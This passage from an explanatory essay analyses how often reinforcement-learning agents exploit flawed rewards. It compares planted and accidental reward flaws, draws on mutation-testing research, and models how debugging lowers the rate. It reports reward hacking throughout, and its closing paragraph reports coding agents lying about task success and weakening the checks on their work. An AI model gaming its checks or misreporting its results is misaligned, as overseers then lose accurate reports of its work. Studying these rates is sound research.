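| Origin | Planted | Accidental | Accidental | Accidental |
| Kind of error | Speed in place of commute time | Too much reward for not being thirsty | Coding mistake | Unintended preference in a learned reward |
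| Gap from the true reward | Large once a car stops | Large when food is far away | As large as possible | Probably small at first |
| Reaching the exploit | Needed a larger network | Easy | Easy | Easy, but gradual |
| Visible in a few runs | Yes | Only in some layouts | Yes | Hardly at first |
| Likely to get an early fix | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The merge exploit is closer to the reversed sign in how quickly someone would notice it, but closer to P23's reward in that a plausible design choice led to the wrong behaviour. A planted flaw can be a good model of how a mistake arises but a poor model of how long it lasts, so it is too simple to call planted flaws realistic or unrealistic in general.

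The nine planted cases also include no learned rewards, only formulas written by people. A developer can search a written formula for the term that causes the trouble, but OpenAI's reward had no goblin term to delete. A similar problem occurs without reinforcement learning. In one case that Rogero cites, a model trained to find pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, then did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

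### How software testers compared artificial and real faults

Software testers have long faced the same question about planted faults. To measure how good a set of tests is, they make small changes to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and count how many of the changed programs, called *mutants*, fail a test. Researchers can generate thousands of mutants, but tests that catch them may not catch real programmers' mistakes.

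In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested whether sets of tests that catch real faults also catch more mutants, which are faults planted deliberately. They used 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs, with a copy of the program from before and after each repair. For each fault, they compared test sets that caught it with test sets that missed it. They controlled for how much of the program each set ran, because tests that run more code tend to catch more faults of both kinds.

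Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults. For 73 percent of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault also exposed mutants that the other tests missed. Another 10 percent would have needed better ways of making mutants, and mutants could not stand in for the remaining 17 percent. Many of these involved the wrong algorithm, or code that should not have been there, and small edits don't imitate such mistakes.

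This result supports using mutants to compare sets of tests, but not to estimate how many faults a program has, because the researcher decides how many mutants to make. Similarly, planted reward flaws might be useful for comparing two agents, or two methods of detecting exploitation, even if agents exploit a very different share of them than of the accidental flaws in ordinary projects.

Results from ordinary programs also may not hold for other kinds of software. Zampetti et al. (2022), who studied bugs in systems that combine software with physical machinery, note that mutants don't always represent real faults and suggest that emerging systems may need their own mutants. Some researchers have begun making mutants for reinforcement learning. Thomas and colleagues derived 15 types from the faults they found and built 8 of them into a tool. They criticise an earlier method, which disturbed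 an agent's observations and rewards, for having no basis in real faults.

Nikanjam and colleagues tested their own fault detector on six programs with real faults and 15 others into which they had copied faults from forum posts and bug reports. Copying these faults makes the kinds of error realistic, but the researchers still decide how often each kind appears.

A study of rewards modeled on the work of Just and colleagues would start with rewards that developers had to correct. It could use the 11 reward-definition faults from GitHub, wherever the project's history still contains the reward from before and after the repair. Researchers could train agents on the faulty version and score them on the corrected one, then plant flaws in the corrected version and see whether the same agents exploit both. Eleven cases would not give a precise rate. If agents exploited six of them, the 95 percent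 Wilson interval would be 28 to 79 percent, about as wide as for the nine planted proxies. The corrected reward may also have flaws of its own.

This study and the one by Just and colleagues would both leave out faults that nobody noticed, and those may be the most important faults in rewards.

### Why 53 percent times five ninths is not an estimate

It is tempting to combine the two best-known rates. In the Hungry Thirsty study, 53 percent of expert rewards failed to encode the task. In the 2022 study, agents exploited five of nine flawed proxies. Multiplying them gives

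**0.53 × 5/9 ≈ 0.30**

which looks like the share of expert rewards that an agent would exploit. Varying the second factor over its interval of 27 to 81 percent gives products from 14 to 43 percent. If the first factor also varies over its own interval, 36 to 70 percent, the most extreme combinations are 10 and 57 percent.

These ranges cover only sampling error, and the calculation has more serious problems. The second factor should be the exploitation rate for the flaws that the first factor counts, but it comes from other people's flaws in other tasks. The correct product would be 48 percent if agents exploited 90 percent of the flaws in the Hungry Thirsty rewards, and 5 percent if they exploited 10 percent. We can't tell from the 2022 study which of these is closer to the true rate.

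Multiplying the 53 percent by 5/9 also removes the same kind of flaw twice. Booth and colleagues tested each reward with its best policy, so their 53 percent already excludes flaws that make no difference to a nearly perfect agent, and the 5/9 excludes them too. For P23, multiplying by 5/9 assumes a 44 percent chance that an agent would not exploit the reward, although staying at the water is one of the easiest things it could learn.

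The table lists the main differences and how each probably biases the 30 percent figure as an estimate of the share of ordinary rewards that a capable agent would exploit.

| Difference | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Both factors leave out flaws that cannot be exploited | Too low |
| A Hungry Thirsty reward fails however small the loss is | Too high |
| Participants had one hour, and most were students | Too high |
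| The game was tiny, and a perfect reward was available | Too low |
| The 2022 study used tasks with conflicting aims and flaws that seemed likely to matter | Too high |
| It counted falls in true reward as networks grew, so it could miss exploits that small networks also find | Too low |
| It tested networks only up to a certain size | Too low |
| The second factor includes no debugging | Too high for finished rewards |

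The biases run in both directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel, because their sizes are unknown and one large bias could outweigh all the others.

A different calculation happens to give almost the same answer. It weights the failure rates in Hungry Thirsty, 17 percent with food and water in adjacent corners and 53 percent with them in opposite corners, by how often each type of layout occurs. If these rates hold for all layouts of each type, an ideal agent with a randomly chosen expert reward and a random layout would do worse than it should in

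**2/3 × 17% + 1/3 × 53% ≈ 29%**

of cases. This uses no data from the 2022 study and counts combinations of a reward and a layout, not rewards. The agreement with 30 percent is a coincidence, and someone who saw only the two final numbers could easily mistake it for confirmation.

#### What debugging could do to the rate

Of all the biases, debugging may be the largest. Suppose an agent exploits a share p of draft rewards, and the designer notices each exploit with probability v and writes a new draft with the same chance of going wrong. The designer stops at the first draft that shows no problem, either because there was no exploit or because nobody noticed it. The share of finished rewards that an agent exploits is then

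**p(1 − v) / (1 − pv)**

The table applies this to the product and to both ends of its range.

| Exploits that the designer notices | p = 14% | p = 30% | p = 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 30% | 43% |
| Half | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 80 percent | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| 95 percent | 1% | 2% | 4% |

If designers go from no debugging to noticing 80 percent of exploits, the result changes more than if p falls from the top of its range to the bottom. However, none of the experiments measures v for ordinary projects. The formula also treats every exploit as equally visible. In practice, designers would find the stopped cars and miss the goblins, so the remaining exploits would be less common but harder to see.

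Booth and colleagues' participants had already done some of this debugging, since they tried about four rewards each. The 53 percent is therefore a rate for partly debugged rewards. First drafts were probably worse, and the study didn't measure rewards that a team had tested for months.

### The controlled rates beside practitioners' figures

Practitioners' remarks and the experimental results can all be true, even though they seem to disagree, because they concern how often different things happen. Irpan calls reward hacking the exception, while another author calls it a daily issue. The experiments found it for 56 percent of planted proxies and 19.3 percent of random ones.

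Suppose a team finishes 100 rewards, redrafting each as often as needed, with p at 30 percent and v at 80 percent. The team needs about 132 drafts, and an agent exploits about 39 of them. The designers catch about 32 of these, leaving about 8 exploited rewards among the finished 100. A designer working on the drafts would see an exploit every few attempts and could reasonably call it a daily issue, while a reviewer of the finished rewards would find exploits in 8 percent, or fewer if the remaining ones are hard to recognise. This is consistent with the single subtle loophole that Knox and colleagues saw in published driving work.

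Of the roughly 112 faults in Thomas and colleagues' classification, 19 concern the definition of the reward and only 9 concern exploration. Even so, these counts don't refute Irpan, who considered too little exploration a more common problem than reward hacking, because an agent can explore too little without any mistake in the program.

The closest figure to an exploitation rate in ordinary use comes from language models. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions for agents lying about whether a task had succeeded or weakening the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and nearly 2 percent of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. GPT-5's rate of 76 percent on impossible tasks is consistent with this, because ordinary users mostly ask for things that can be done. The 2 percent also covers only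 severe cases, and it includes lies to the user that no automatic grader would have rewarded.
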